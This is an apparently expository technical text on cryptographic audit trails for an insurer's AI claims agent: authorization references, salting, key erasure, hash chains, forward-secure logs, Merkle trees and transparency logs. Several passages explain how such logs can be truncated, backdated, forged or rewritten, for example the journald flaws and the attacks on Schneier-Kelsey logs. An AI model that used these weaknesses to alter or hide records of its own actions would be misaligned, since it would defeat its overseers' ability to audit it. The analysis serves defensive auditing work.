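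A second identifier, authorization_ref, ties these records to one particular approval. Software computes it from the action_ref, the scope of the approval, the time of the decision in milliseconds, and the name of the policy. It puts the four values into canonical form and hashes them with SHA-256. In the published example the canonical form is:

`{"action_ref":"104812928eb50e0e1ad28f379f8ade03ea0f479ac7abd1bbf9205e9317665c7f","authorized_scope":"autogen:guardrail","decision_ts":1749513600000,"policy_id":"guardrail-policy-v1"}`

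The resulting authorization_ref is:

`b9f8494a4a5943687d105769556be2963271e37f2216d2afd279e5b260261327`

Because the action's own reference is part of the input, an insurer that tries to reuse the approval of one claim for another will get a different value. An observer with all three records makes four checks:

1. **Same action.** The action_ref in the pre-execution record equals the one in the action receipt.
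2. **Same proposal.** The observer hashes the arguments that the agent proposed, as the insurer discloses them, and gets the digest on record.
3. **Same execution.** The observer computes a digest of the arguments that were actually used, from the action receipt, and it equals the one in the pre-execution record.
4. **Same approval.** The authorization_ref in the pre-execution record equals the one in the action receipt.

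The proposed action and the executed action need separate checks because a policy gate may change what the agent proposed. For example, the agent might propose to refuse the whole claim, and the gate might let it refuse only the cost of the new floor.

A trail that passes the first three checks and fails the fourth proves only that the two records disagree. Etcheverry and Ives say it proves that the action went ahead under a different approval from the one on record, but a software fault could also cause the disagreement.

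The insurer can complete the pre-execution record only after the decision and before the action, because the record must contain authorization_ref, which depends on the time of the decision.

The hash also omits the verdict and the approver. An approval and a denial of the same action, in the same millisecond and under the same policy and scope, therefore have the same authorization_ref, so the signature on the decision record must cover the verdict and the approver. Etcheverry and Ives require the signer to be independent of the agent whose action it authorises and to sign before the outcome is final, which rules out a reviewer who certifies the record afterwards.

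### Citing a policy and having it in force

Suppose that version 7 of the slow-leak rule replaced version 6 at noon on 2 February, and that it sends any claim above £5,000 to a human. An agent that had loaded version 6 at 11:59 refused another customer's claim for £8,000 at 12:01. The record of the refusal cites version 6, which a manager had properly approved, and every digest matches. But the refusal broke the insurer's rules, because version 6 had expired a minute earlier.

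Etcheverry and Ives describe this problem and a similar one in which the insurer downgrades an agent's trust rating between the claim of authority and the action. They propose three optional fields for the action receipt. The first gives the policy version in force when the gate admitted the action. The second gives the time at which the software confirmed the agent's authority, and the third gives the time at which it last checked that the agent's credentials had not been revoked. If that last check was 0.8 seconds before the refusal, the credentials could have been revoked in between, but the observer knows how long the uncertain period was. If these fields are missing, Etcheverry and Ives advise observers to treat the period around a policy change as impossible to audit, but not to reject the record.

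On its own, the policy_version field is only the insurer's statement. It does not prove that the policy was still current, although they write that it does. An agent with an outdated copy of the rules could fill in "version 6" in good faith. To find out which version was in force, an observer has to compare the time of the action with the governance history entries that put each version into effect and retired it. Sato's digest of the active rules helps because it changes if someone edits the text, while a name such as "guardrail-policy-v1" stays the same. Both comparisons depend on trustworthy clocks, so the times should come from a system that the insurer does not control.

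### Following the letter back to the policy and its approver

The customer's own refusal letter is dated 10 March, and her claim was for £3,200. If the letter carries both the action_ref and a digest of the whole evidence record, an observer could proceed as follows.

1. **The reference.** She recomputes the action_ref from its four fields and compares it with the letter.
2. **The record.** She hashes the complete record and compares the result with the second digest, which also covers the verdict and the ground for refusal.
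3. **The signature.** She checks it with the insurer's public key, which she has to get from somewhere other than the record. As the Internet-Draft *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) explains, a key enclosed with a signed record can show that the contents are intact but not who issued them. A forger could enclose a key too.
4. **The approval of this action.** She makes the four checks on the three records. She also reads the verdict and confirms that the decision came before the refusal.
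5. **The policy version.** The record names version 7 and gives its digest. She hashes the text of version 7 and compares. The governance history shows that this version took effect on 2 February and that version 8 replaced it on 9 April, so it was in force on 10 March.
6. **The approver.** An Approval event shows that the head of household claims signed off version 7 on 30 January, on condition that the agent had a plumber's report. She checks the signature and the date, and confirms that her claim was below the limit and that the context field lists such a report. Whether this manager was entitled to approve the rule is a separate question, which the insurer's own rules on authority have to answer.
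7. **The correction.** An audit on 2 April found that the agent had been treating sudden failures of old pipes as slow leaks. On 14 April the insurer overturned the refusal in a new evidence record. She checks that the new record contains the digest of the old one, and that the old one still matches her letter.

The last step is the easiest to miss because a record can contain the digest of an earlier record but not of a later one, so the original refusal can't point her to the correction. She has to ask for every record since 10 March that refers to her claim, and an insurer that doesn't want to reopen the case could leave the correction out of its reply. An index that others can also search would make the correction harder to withhold.

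The customer can complete the first three steps with the letter, the record and a trustworthy copy of the public key. The rest require the three-record trail and parts of the governance history, which an insurer is more likely to show to an auditor or a court. In Sato's scheme, the operator grants outside auditors access for a limited time and scope, and the log records when that access begins and ends. The auditor receives a signed package of session summaries, log entries, alerts and the stated reasons for policies and decisions. If the insurer supplies only a reference to an approval, the observer should not yet count it as an approval. Rampalli points out that until someone follows the reference and checks what it leads to, it shows only that the record's producer claims to have authority.

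### Keeping records private but checkable

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each event into two parts so that an insurer can keep a sensitive file private and still let outsiders check it. The payload holds the full contents, and the recorder can encrypt it and store it separately. The event record has a fixed size and holds an identifier, a sequence number, the digest of the payload, the digest of the previous event record, and a few plain-text details, such as the tool name and the time.

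All the integrity checks run on event records, so an outsider can confirm that a record is authentic without reading the payload. An auditor with a key can also decrypt the payload, hash it, and compare the result with the digest in the event record. Event records have a fixed size, so their length doesn't leak information, which was Kao's concern about ordinary logs. But anyone who can see the event records could still notice a long run of refusals on one afternoon from the plain-text details.

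Anyone can test guesses against the digest in the event record, even when the payload is encrypted, because the digest is computed from the unencrypted payload. Rampalli recommends salting values that are easy to guess, such as a date of birth. The insurer adds a long random number, the salt, to the value before hashing and keeps it with the private contents. An attacker would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if it is 128 bits long. An observer who is entitled to see the value receives the salt with it and can recompute the digest.

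Salts also let the insurer disclose only part of a record. It hashes each field with its own salt, lists the field digests, and computes the record's digest from that list. It can then show the customer the ground for refusal but only the digest of a withheld field, such as a neighbour's statement. She can still confirm that the list matches the digest in her letter and that the ground for refusal is part of the record.

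If the insurer alters data before passing it on, for example by replacing names with initials, the digest will no longer match. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026) proposes accompanying such disclosures with a statement that lists the kinds of values changed, how they were changed, and how many there were, without revealing any of the values.

#### One key for each event

An auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand should be able to read those three and no others. Bindschaedler and colleagues achieve this with keys on several levels. The recorder groups events into batches called epochs. From one master secret it derives a key for each epoch, and from each epoch key it derives a key for each event:

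`epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch identifier)`

`event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)`

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. It works in one direction only, so an auditor who holds three event keys cannot work back to the epoch key or derive any other event key. The insurer can derive each key again when needed, so it does not have to store thousands of them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, however, that anyone who obtains an epoch key can derive every event key in that epoch and read every event. Their scheme keeps disclosure selective when the operator cooperates with an audit, but not when a subpoena compels the operator to hand over the epoch key. With epochs of 100 events, the size they used in most of their tests, an order meant for one event in the customer's claim could expose 99 others, many of them about other people. Smaller epochs would expose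 fewer events. Giving each event an independent random key would remove the problem, but the insurer would have to store and protect every key. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs of compliance with a policy as a future alternative.

#### Erasure by destroying keys

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain at that point. An insurer that has to erase a customer's data can instead destroy the key that decrypts it and leave the event record in place. The digests still match, and nobody can read the payload, even in backups the insurer has forgotten.

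When keys are derived, deleting an event key leaves its payload recoverable as long as the epoch key exists, because HKDF can produce the same event key again. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to destroy or re-wrap the epoch-key material. That is not enough, since the master secret can regenerate the epoch key. Destroying the epoch key would also make every other payload in the epoch unreadable. The insurer would therefore first have to decrypt the payloads it wants to keep and re-encrypt them under new, unrelated keys, then destroy the old keys and the master secret they were derived from. The event records would remain unchanged, because their digests cover the unencrypted contents.

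*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a simpler method for a system that checks the actions of AI agents. When a retention period ends, the software empties the encrypted fields but keeps the row, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover digests and decisions rather than the encrypted data. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, although the software deletes the encrypted data and not the key. Anyone with the master key could therefore still read any backup that holds the encrypted fields.

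Both methods leave a digest behind after the erasure. Someone could test guesses about the erased contents against that digest unless the insurer salted the contents and erased the salt along with the payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data-protection law.

The plain-text parts of a record are harder to erase. Sato suggests replacing personal identifiers in archived entries with pseudonyms while keeping the links between entries. But the enforcement component has already signed those entries, so changing an identifier would invalidate the signature. The insurer would have to use pseudonyms from the start and store the list that connects them to real people somewhere that allows the list to be deleted.

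## What is proved about signed records and hash chains

The customer's checks all rely on the assumption that nobody can alter a signed record, or move it within a sequence, without causing a digest or signature mismatch. Kao states this assumption as three theorems. Each describes a game and shows that any attacker who could win it could also find a hash collision or forge a signature, and nobody knows a practical way to do either for the functions in use. The two theorems about single records are correct, though one of them does not constrain the operator. The theorem about chains has a misleading name and a gap in its proof.

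### A record of fixed size

Kao reduces every event to a fixed number of digests, k, and one signature. The designer chooses k encoding functions, φ₀ to φₖ₋₁, each of which picks out one part of an event E. For the refused claim, one function might return the claim number, another the plumber's report and another the policy version. H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

```
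Generate(E):            f_i = H(φ_i(E))  for each of the k fields
                        ev  = (f_0, ..., f_{k-1})
                        σ   = Sign(private key, ev)

Verify(E, ev, σ):       recompute every f_i from E; reject if any differs
                        reject if σ is not a valid signature on ev
                        otherwise accept

Link(ev_1, ..., ev_n):  ℓ_0 = a string of zero bits, as long as a digest
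                        ℓ_j = H(ℓ_{j-1} ‖ ev_j)
                        output ℓ_n
```

Verify takes the event itself as an input, so an observer who holds only the digests can check the signature and nothing else.

In Kao's experience, 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical workflows. With 12 fields, 256-bit digests and a 64-byte signature, a record is 12 × 32 + 64 = 448 bytes. The size is the same whether a claim has a one-line form or forty photographs, and records for a million decisions take up 448 megabytes. In Kao's benchmarks, generating each record took tens of microseconds.

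Every record is the same size, so a company that stores them for the insurer cannot tell from a record's length what kind of event it describes. The digests can still reveal this because Kao's construction adds no salt. If one field holds only the type of action, the storage company can hash "claim.refuse" once and count the refusals. Kao leaves the encodings to the designer and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft now in version 01, recommends a keyed hash for easily guessed values, so that only someone with the key can test a guess. The insurer also has to store the photographs, and those files still vary in size.

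### One record, one event

Kao's evidence-binding game asks whether anyone can make one signed record fit two events, such as a refusal for late notification and a refusal for fraud. The attacker knows the public key and may ask for signed records of any events it likes. It wins if it produces two different events, E and E′, and one pair (ev, σ) that Verify accepts for both. An attacker's advantage, written Adv, is its probability of winning, and the theorem bounds it:

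`Adv(binding) ≤ k · Adv(collision)`

If Verify accepts both events, then H(φᵢ(E)) and H(φᵢ(E′)) both equal fᵢ in every field. Because the events are different, Kao requires their encodings to differ in at least one field. In that field, two different inputs have the same digest, which is a collision.

The factor k appears because Kao's collision finder guesses which field to look at. It could compare the encodings field by field instead, so the bound holds without the factor. The factor also makes little practical difference. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, an attacker who computes 2^80 digests has about a 2^−97 chance of finding a collision, and multiplying by 12 raises that only to about 2^−93.

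This theorem is useful against a dishonest operator because its proof does not assume the signing key is secret. Even with the key, the insurer cannot make one record fit two events. But the encodings must cover everything that matters. If they omit the ground for refusal, as action_ref does, the insurer can change that ground without finding a collision.

### Forging a record for a new event

In the tamper-detection game the attacker again knows the public key and can have events of its choice signed. It wins by producing a valid record for an event that it never submitted for signing. The bound has an extra term for the chance of forging a signature:

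`Adv(tampering) ≤ k · Adv(collision) + Adv(forgery)`

Kao considers two cases. If the winning record contains the same digests as a record the signer produced for another event, the binding argument yields a collision. If the signer never signed those digests, the attacker has forged a signature.

Signing protects the insurer's records from hackers, contractors and staff without access to the key, but it doesn't protect the customer from the insurer, which can sign whatever it likes.

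The theorem does not prove Kao's further remark that tamper detection guarantees that valid evidence can only come from "honest executions". In the game, the signer signs every event the attacker submits, including events that never happened. A compromised claims agent could send a false event to an honest signing service and receive a valid record of it.

### Linking records into a chain

Kao uses Link to address the order of records and whether any are missing, which neither theorem covers. Link builds a hash chain whose last digest, ℓₙ, depends on the whole sequence.

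In the third game, the attacker must produce two different sequences of records, S and S′, with the same final digest. Kao's bound is

`Adv(chain) ≤ n · Adv(collision)`

where n is the length of the longer sequence. For a million records and the same attacker as before, this is about 2^−77.

For two sequences of equal length, the proof works backwards from the end. The final digests are equal, so either the inputs to the last hash were equal or the attacker has found a collision. If the inputs were equal, the last records match and so do the digests before them, and the same argument applies one step earlier. The sequences differ somewhere, so one of these steps must give a collision.

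Kao calls this property non-equivocation, which normally means that an operator cannot show different histories to different people. The theorem does not prove that. Suppose the insurer gives the regulator a chain containing a supervisor's objection and gives the customer a chain without it. The insurer has equivocated, but it has not won Kao's game, because the two chains have different final digests. The theorem implies that the regulator and the customer would discover the difference if they compared final digests, but it does not ensure that they compare them. Toraman states that no check on a chain can detect a second history that the operator withholds.

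#### The gap for chains of different lengths

When one sequence is longer than the other, collision resistance is not enough. Imagine that someone knows a record e for which

`H(0 ‖ e) = 0`

where 0 stands for the string of zero bits that starts every chain. After hashing e, the chain is back at its starting value. The two-record sequence (e, x) and the one-record sequence (x) therefore both end in H(0 ‖ x). Two different histories share a final digest, and nobody has found two inputs with the same output.

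Kao's proof pads the shorter chain with copies of its last digest and compares the two chains from the start. In one case it derives an equation of the form H(ℓ ‖ ev) = ℓ, which Kao treats as a collision even though it has only one hash input and a collision needs two. Elsewhere, the proof compares a real hashing step with a padded step, where the shorter chain hashed nothing.

The chain theorem is false for some hash functions whose collisions are hard to find. One example puts a 1 in front of every output of a good hash function with 255-bit outputs, except that the input 0 ‖ e gives 256 zeros. Collisions are as hard to find as in the original function, because no other input produces all zeros.

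Comparing the chains from the end gives a correct bound. If the comparison reaches the start of the shorter chain without finding a collision, the longer chain must have passed through the all-zero digest. The bound is therefore the chance of finding a collision plus the chance of finding an input that hashes to zero. No such input is known for SHA-256, and finding one by trial would take around 2^256 attempts, so the gap poses no practical danger to an insurer that uses that hash function.

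This gap is also easy to close. If the insurer commits to the number of records along with the final digest, two chains of different lengths can never match, and the proof for equal lengths covers the remaining cases. Marking the first record differently also works. Toraman gives the first record a null value where later records have a digest. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), another Internet-Draft, omits the field from the first record. A later record that followed an all-zero digest would have to include the zeros, so nobody could pass it off as the first.

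Kao's Link hashes the digests in each record but not the signature on them. The insurer could therefore replace the signature on an old record with one made by a different key without changing the final digest. A saved digest would still fix the record's contents, but not which key originally signed it. Farley's design also differs from Kao's in that it hashes the complete signed record, so a new signature on the same contents changes the chain.

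### Tampering with a chain of five records

A toy hash illustrates the limits of what a chain can reveal. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number representing the new record, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the insurer's file stores each digest beside its record.

| Record | Number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim arrives | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
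| 2. Plumber's report arrives | 45 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3. Agent refuses the claim | 83 | 29 × 7 + 83 = 286 | 86 |
| 4. Letter goes out | 24 | 86 × 7 + 24 = 626 | 26 |
| 5. Supervisor notes that the refusal was wrong | 66 | 26 × 7 + 66 = 248 | 48 |

Now someone tampers with the file but leaves the stored digests as they were. An observer recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares.

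| Change | Digests now in the file | Digests the observer computes | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit record 3 from 83 to 38 | 12, 29, 86, 26, 48 | 12, 29, 41, 11, 43 | Yes, at record 3 |
| Delete record 3 | 12, 29, 26, 48 | 12, 29, 27, 55 | Yes, at the gap |
| Swap records 3 and 4 | 12, 29, 26, 86, 48 | 12, 29, 27, 72, 70 | Yes, at the swap |
| Remove record 5 | 12, 29, 86, 26 | 12, 29, 86, 26 | No |

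The removal of record 5 goes undetected because each record in a chain links only to earlier records. Record 4 was complete before record 5 existed, so nothing in it depends on record 5. The four remaining records are exactly what an unaltered file would have contained before record 5 was added.

A more careful tamperer would also overwrite the stored digests. After editing record 3, they could make the file consistent again by writing 41, 11 and 43 into it, because recomputing a chain requires no secret. In Kao's design, each signature covers only its own record, so someone without the signing key could delete or reorder records and then recompute the chain. The insurer can prevent this by storing the previous link in one of the k fields, as Kao suggests, so that the signature also fixes the record's position. An outsider would then need the key to rebuild the chain, but the insurer could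 still rebuild it because it holds the key.

The insurer can therefore make any of the four changes unnoticed unless someone outside the company has saved a digest. Someone who saved the final digest, 48, would detect all four. If the refusal letter included the digest at record 3, which is 86, the customer can detect an edit, deletion or swap that affects the first three records. She can't detect the removal of the supervisor's note, because it came after record 3.

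The toy function is useless for security, because anyone could adjust a later record until the final digest was 48 again. With SHA-256, finding such an adjustment is computationally infeasible.

### Finding out whether the end is missing

The newest records are often the ones that somebody most wants to remove. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an intruder will want to delete the entries made just before the break-in. For the insurer, the newest entry may be the one that records the mistake. In version 03 of his draft, dated 29 August 2026, Farley added an explicit warning that every remaining link and signature is still valid after someone cuts off the newest records. To detect the cut, an observer needs a commitment to both the number of records and the last digest, kept somewhere that the issuer cannot rewrite.

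Toraman specifies such a commitment, called a checkpoint, which contains the name of the chain, the position of the latest record, that record's digest, the time and a signature. If the customer holds a checkpoint for position 5 with digest 48, and the insurer shows her four records ending in digest 26, the records conflict with the checkpoint. Toraman forbids the checking software from reporting this as a deletion, because the insurer might instead have signed two different histories or made a mistake when signing the checkpoint.

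An older checkpoint can also be consistent with a longer chain. If her checkpoint gives digest 86 for position 3, and the insurer shows five records with digest 86 in third place, the chain has only grown. If she has no checkpoint, the software must report that it can't tell whether records are missing from the end, rather than report that nothing is missing.

Whether a checkpoint can reveal missing records depends on how the observer got it. If the insurer supplies both the chain and the checkpoint, it can remove the newest records and provide a checkpoint made before they existed, which will still pass because Toraman's checkpoints never expire. Another party whose key the observer trusts could also sign a checkpoint for the shortened chain, unless the observer has a list of which keys may sign for which agent. A later refusal letter to another policyholder would make a good checkpoint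 if it included the latest digest, but the two policyholders would have to find each other.

A supplier whose key the observer trusts could also add false records to the end of the insurer's chain, well formed and correctly linked, under the name of the insurer's agent. Toraman requires each agent to use one key identifier throughout a chain, so the supplier's key would reveal the addition. The rule fails if the supplier invents a new agent name, because the draft doesn't limit which agents may write to a chain. The rule also requires the insurer to start a new chain whenever it changes a key.

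### When someone steals the signing key

A thief who copies the insurer's private key in June can sign a record dated March, and the signature will be valid. Kao assumes in the proofs that the key stays secret and leaves the case where it doesn't to future work. In the April 2026 version of his draft, Farley warns that every record signed with a stolen key becomes suspect, including the genuine ones. He recommends replacing keys regularly and publishing the period in which each was valid. That helps against forged records dated outside the period, but a thief can choose a date within it.

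Digests that an outside party saved before the key was stolen are still good evidence. The key doesn't make collisions any easier to find, so the thief cannot change a record covered by one of these digests undetected. For records without such a digest, the insurer has to limit what a stolen key can do.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed changing the key after every entry, so that the machine no longer holds the keys that protected its earlier entries. Cryptographers call this forward security. The scheme, which Schneier and Kelsey had already described in a conference paper, uses message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute, and checking it takes the same key. The machine that keeps the log shares a first key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it does the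 following:

```
Y_j     = H(Y_{j-1}, encrypted entry, entry type)
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
A_{j+1} = H(A_j), then erase A_j
```

Y is an ordinary hash chain and Z is the tag on its current value. The machine also derives the encryption key for each entry from A_j and erases it after use.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after the machine has written entry 80 and replaced the key A₈₀ with A₈₁. To rewrite entry 79, the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards to get A₇₉. The trusted machine kept A₀, so it can compute every key by running the function forwards. An intruder who breaks in after the machine writes entry 80 but before it erases A₈₀ can rewrite entry 80.

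The intruder can write anything from entry 81 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries made after a machine is compromised, and that an intruder who removes nothing may leave no trace. The intruder might also log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that investigators trust the entries in between. The scheme also depends on erasing every copy of the old keys, because anyone who found A₅₀ in an old backup could compute every later key.

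#### Two attacks on the scheme

In the truncation attack, one of two that Ma and Tsudik describe, the intruder deletes entries 71 to 80 from the machine before it has sent them to the trusted machine. The tags on the remaining entries are all correct, and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries there should be. Without A₇₁, which is gone, the intruder cannot continue the log from entry 71, so the log has to look as though nothing has happened since entry 70. Schneier and Kelsey provide for a special closing entry, so a properly closed log does not have this weakness.

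The delayed-detection attack exploits a shortcut in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, which lets a third party check a log by sending only the last chain value and its tag to the trusted machine. They reasoned that a valid tag on the last value covers every earlier entry. Suppose the logging machine last uploaded its log at entry 50, the break-in came at entry 80, and an auditor checks the log at entry 100. The intruder rewrites entries 51 to 79, recomputes the chain, and uses the stolen key to make valid tags for entries 80 to 100. The last tag is valid, so the auditor accepts the log. Checking every tag separately would expose the change at entry 51.

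Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to merge each new signature into a single running signature and then erase the individual one. An intruder who wants to keep only the first 70 entries needs the running signature from entry 70, which the machine has since overwritten. In one version of the scheme, anyone with the public key can check the running signature, so the auditor no longer depends on a trusted machine. But checking one entry means checking the whole log. If the machine keeps the individual signatures to make single checks easier, an intruder can combine the first 70 to recreate the running signature from entry 70, and preventing that requires an extension to the scheme.

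#### Forward security and a dishonest insurer

None of this stops the insurer itself from keeping a copy of A₀, or of every running signature, and rewriting the log whenever it likes. Kelsey acknowledged this in a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so the customer could not be given the key and would have to rely on the trusted machine's check. Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, which would let the customer check the log herself but would not stop a dishonest insurer from rewriting it.

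Forward security is still worth having, because an outsider may take over an AI agent's machine, and the insurer will then want to know which records it can rely on. But a proof about the keys does not guarantee that the software uses them correctly. Journald, the standard logging program on most Linux systems, has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. It seals the entries from each period, for example 15 minutes, with a separate key and then destroys that key. Dörre and Ottenhues found in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that an intruder could nevertheless forge entries for any time in the past.

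The method of generating keys was sound, but the checking tool did not check that an old entry was sealed with a key from the right period. An intruder could therefore backdate entries and seal them with the current key. The tool also did not check for gaps between sealed periods, so an intruder could delete entries. A third flaw let an intruder hide entries from anyone who viewed the log through a filter. All three flaws had been there since 2012.

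Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, an entry in a public list of security flaws, describes how an attacker could truncate a sealed log and resume sealing without causing an error. The vendor reportedly denied that this was a vulnerability, but the entry lists the versions in the Debian releases bullseye and bookworm as vulnerable.

Dörre and Ottenhues defined a formal security game for the complete log rather than for the keys alone. The attacker may have entries sealed, let periods pass, then break in and take the current key. It wins if the checking tool accepts a false history of an earlier period. An attacker can win this game against the old journald design, but Dörre and Ottenhues proved that a corrected design is secure in it. Version 255 of systemd, the software suite that contains journald, included fixes for the forgery and truncation flaws.

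The corrected tool also reports the time span for which the seals are valid. If an administrator checks the log at 9:00 and the last valid seal is from 8:15, the administrator can see that periods are missing, even though the remaining entries are intact. Entries from the period in progress when the intruder arrives lack this protection because journald has not yet sealed them.

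## Public logs, timestamps and witnesses

An insurer that holds its own keys can rewrite its own log, so the customer depends on digests that somebody outside the company has saved. A transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check, keeps such digests in one place. With a hash chain, the customer would have to rehash every later record to confirm that her refusal is part of a chain with a known final digest, and a log shared by many companies might have millions of records. Most transparency logs therefore use a Merkle tree, a tree of digests whose top value, the root, commits to every record beneath it.

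### One record among eight

The toy hash used earlier for chains also works for a tree. It joins two digests by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. In the tree below, the bottom row holds the digests of eight records, and each number in the higher rows comes from joining the two beneath it.

```
                  84
            /            \
          08              28
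        /    \          /    \
      29      05      93      77
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    12  45  83  24  66  31  58  71
```

Record 3, with digest 83, is the refusal. The customer has that record and knows the root, 84. Instead of the other seven records, she needs only three digests: 24 for record 4, 29 for records 1 and 2 together, and 28 for records 5 to 8.

```
83 × 7 + 24 = 605  →  05
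29 × 7 + 05 = 208  →  08
08 × 7 + 28 =  84  →  84
```

She arrives at the root, so record 3 is in the tree. The three digests form an inclusion proof, and she uses the record's position to decide whether each one goes on the left or the right. If the insurer had changed the record so that its digest was 38, the same steps would have produced 79 instead.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one digest to an inclusion proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2^20, or 1,048,576, records, so a proof for one record among a million needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

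The root changes whenever someone adds a record, so an observer also needs to know whether the new tree still contains the old one. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had six records. It was 49, which comes from 08 and 93. The log operator now sends her a consistency proof made up of 08, 93 and 77, and she calculates both roots:

```
old root:   08 × 7 + 93 = 149  →  49
new root:   93 × 7 + 77 = 728  →  28
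            08 × 7 + 28 =  84  →  84
```

The same 08 and 93 lead to both roots, so the first six records are identical and in the same order in both trees. With a real hash function, an operator who had altered or removed one of them could not find digests that pass this check. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines both proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Under its rules, a consistency proof for a million records needs at most 21 digests.

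Inclusion and consistency proofs cannot detect an event that nobody submitted. If a supervisor overruled the agent by telephone and no one logged the call, every record in the tree still has a valid inclusion proof and every root is consistent with the one before. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* mentions another kind of proof, available for some data structures, that an entry is absent. A customer could use such a proof to show that the insurer never logged the call, but she would still have to prove that the call took place.

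### One payment or two

When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, Bitcoin's software pairs the last digest with a copy of itself. As Voight (2012) explained in *Full Disclosure*, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. The copying can also happen higher up the tree, so [a, b, c, d, e, f] has the same root as [a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f].

An attacker could use this flaw to disable a computer on the Bitcoin network. The attacker would take a valid block of transactions, repeat one of them and send the result to the victim. Because the repeated transaction spent the same money twice, the victim's software would reject the block and store its digest. When the valid block arrived with the same digest, the software would skip it as a block it already had. Voight published the details only after at least 80% of the network had protection. The developers changed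 the software to reject any block with duplicate transactions before storing it. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, but a variant returned in a 2016 release and developers found another in 2023.

In an insurer's log, the same ambiguity could leave an auditor unsure whether the agent paid £3,200 once or twice. This matters in practice because Bindschaedler and colleagues also duplicate the last leaf (a digest in the bottom row) when the number of events is not a power of two. Their usual epoch has 100 events, so the recorder has to pad even a full epoch.

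Bindschaedler and colleagues do not discuss the ambiguity, but an observer who reads the event records can resolve it using the sequence number and previous digest in each one. A genuine second payment would have the next sequence number and therefore a different digest, while a copy of record 100 would repeat the number 100 and point back to record 99. An observer with only the root and some digests cannot make this comparison, and the anchor they describe does not include the number of events. The checking software must therefore reject repeated sequence numbers. Adding the number of events to the anchor would be safer, because it would resolve the ambiguity even if the software skipped this check.

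Laurie and colleagues avoid copying altogether. In their rule, the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of records, and the right branch takes the rest. With three records, a and b go to the left and c stands alone on the right:

`root = H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ H(0 ‖ a) ‖ H(0 ‖ b)) ‖ H(0 ‖ c))`

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark whether the input is a record or a pair of digests. Without them, someone could pass off a pair of digests as a record. Bitcoin has no such markers and its digests are 32 bytes long, so a 64-byte transaction can look like two digests. Bitcoin Optech describes how an attacker could exploit this, at some expense, to deceive lightweight programs that check inclusion proofs without reading whole blocks. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) describes an attack on Core Chain, a separate system that relies on such a program, in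 which forged proofs could remove everyone's voting power. Each Flight Recorder event record contains two digests and several other fields, so it is longer than 64 bytes, and software that checks the format should not mistake it for a pair of digests.

### Registering the refusal

An insurer that kept the tree on its own server would still control it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how a company can register signed statements in a log run by someone else. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Unlike the drafts for AI agents, it is a Proposed Standard with IETF consensus. The architecture is usually called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Its examples concern software supply chains, but the log can register statements without interpreting their subject matter.

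| Role or object | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The insurer, which signs the statement |
| Signed statement | The evidence record, or a digest of it, with the insurer's signature |
| Registration policy | The conditions that a statement must meet to enter the log |
| Transparency service | The organisation that runs the log |
| Log receipt | The service's signed proof that it registered the statement |
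| Relying party | The customer, an auditor, a regulator or a court |

The refusal would enter the log as follows.

1. The insurer hashes the evidence record, because the claims file is too sensitive to send out, and signs a statement containing the digest. The signed header names the issuer and a subject, here claim 48213.
2. The insurer identifies itself to the transparency service and submits the statement.
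3. The service checks the signature with the insurer's public key and confirms that the required headers are present.
4. The service applies its current registration policy. It must register that policy in the log too, along with the list of keys and authorities it trusts, so that an auditor can repeat the checks later.
5. The service adds the statement to the tree.
6. The service returns a log receipt, which contains the size of the tree, the statement's position, the digests of the inclusion proof and a signature on the root.
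7. The insurer attaches the log receipt to the statement and sends both to the customer with the letter.

The service must register the statement before it releases a log receipt. In Certificate Transparency, a log can return a signed timestamp before it adds the certificate, so an observer has to check later that the log added it.

The customer can check the log receipt offline. In the procedure Steele and colleagues describe, her software calculates the root from the statement and the inclusion proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. They recommend leaving the root out of the log receipt, because a carelessly written program might otherwise verify the signature on the included root without checking that the proof leads to the same one.

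Registration also makes it easier to find corrections, such as the April one that the original refusal could not reference. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that an issuer register a correction under the same issuer and subject names as the original. Anyone with access to the log can then look up everything the insurer has registered about claim 48213. The standard does not specify how the customer would learn of a new entry.

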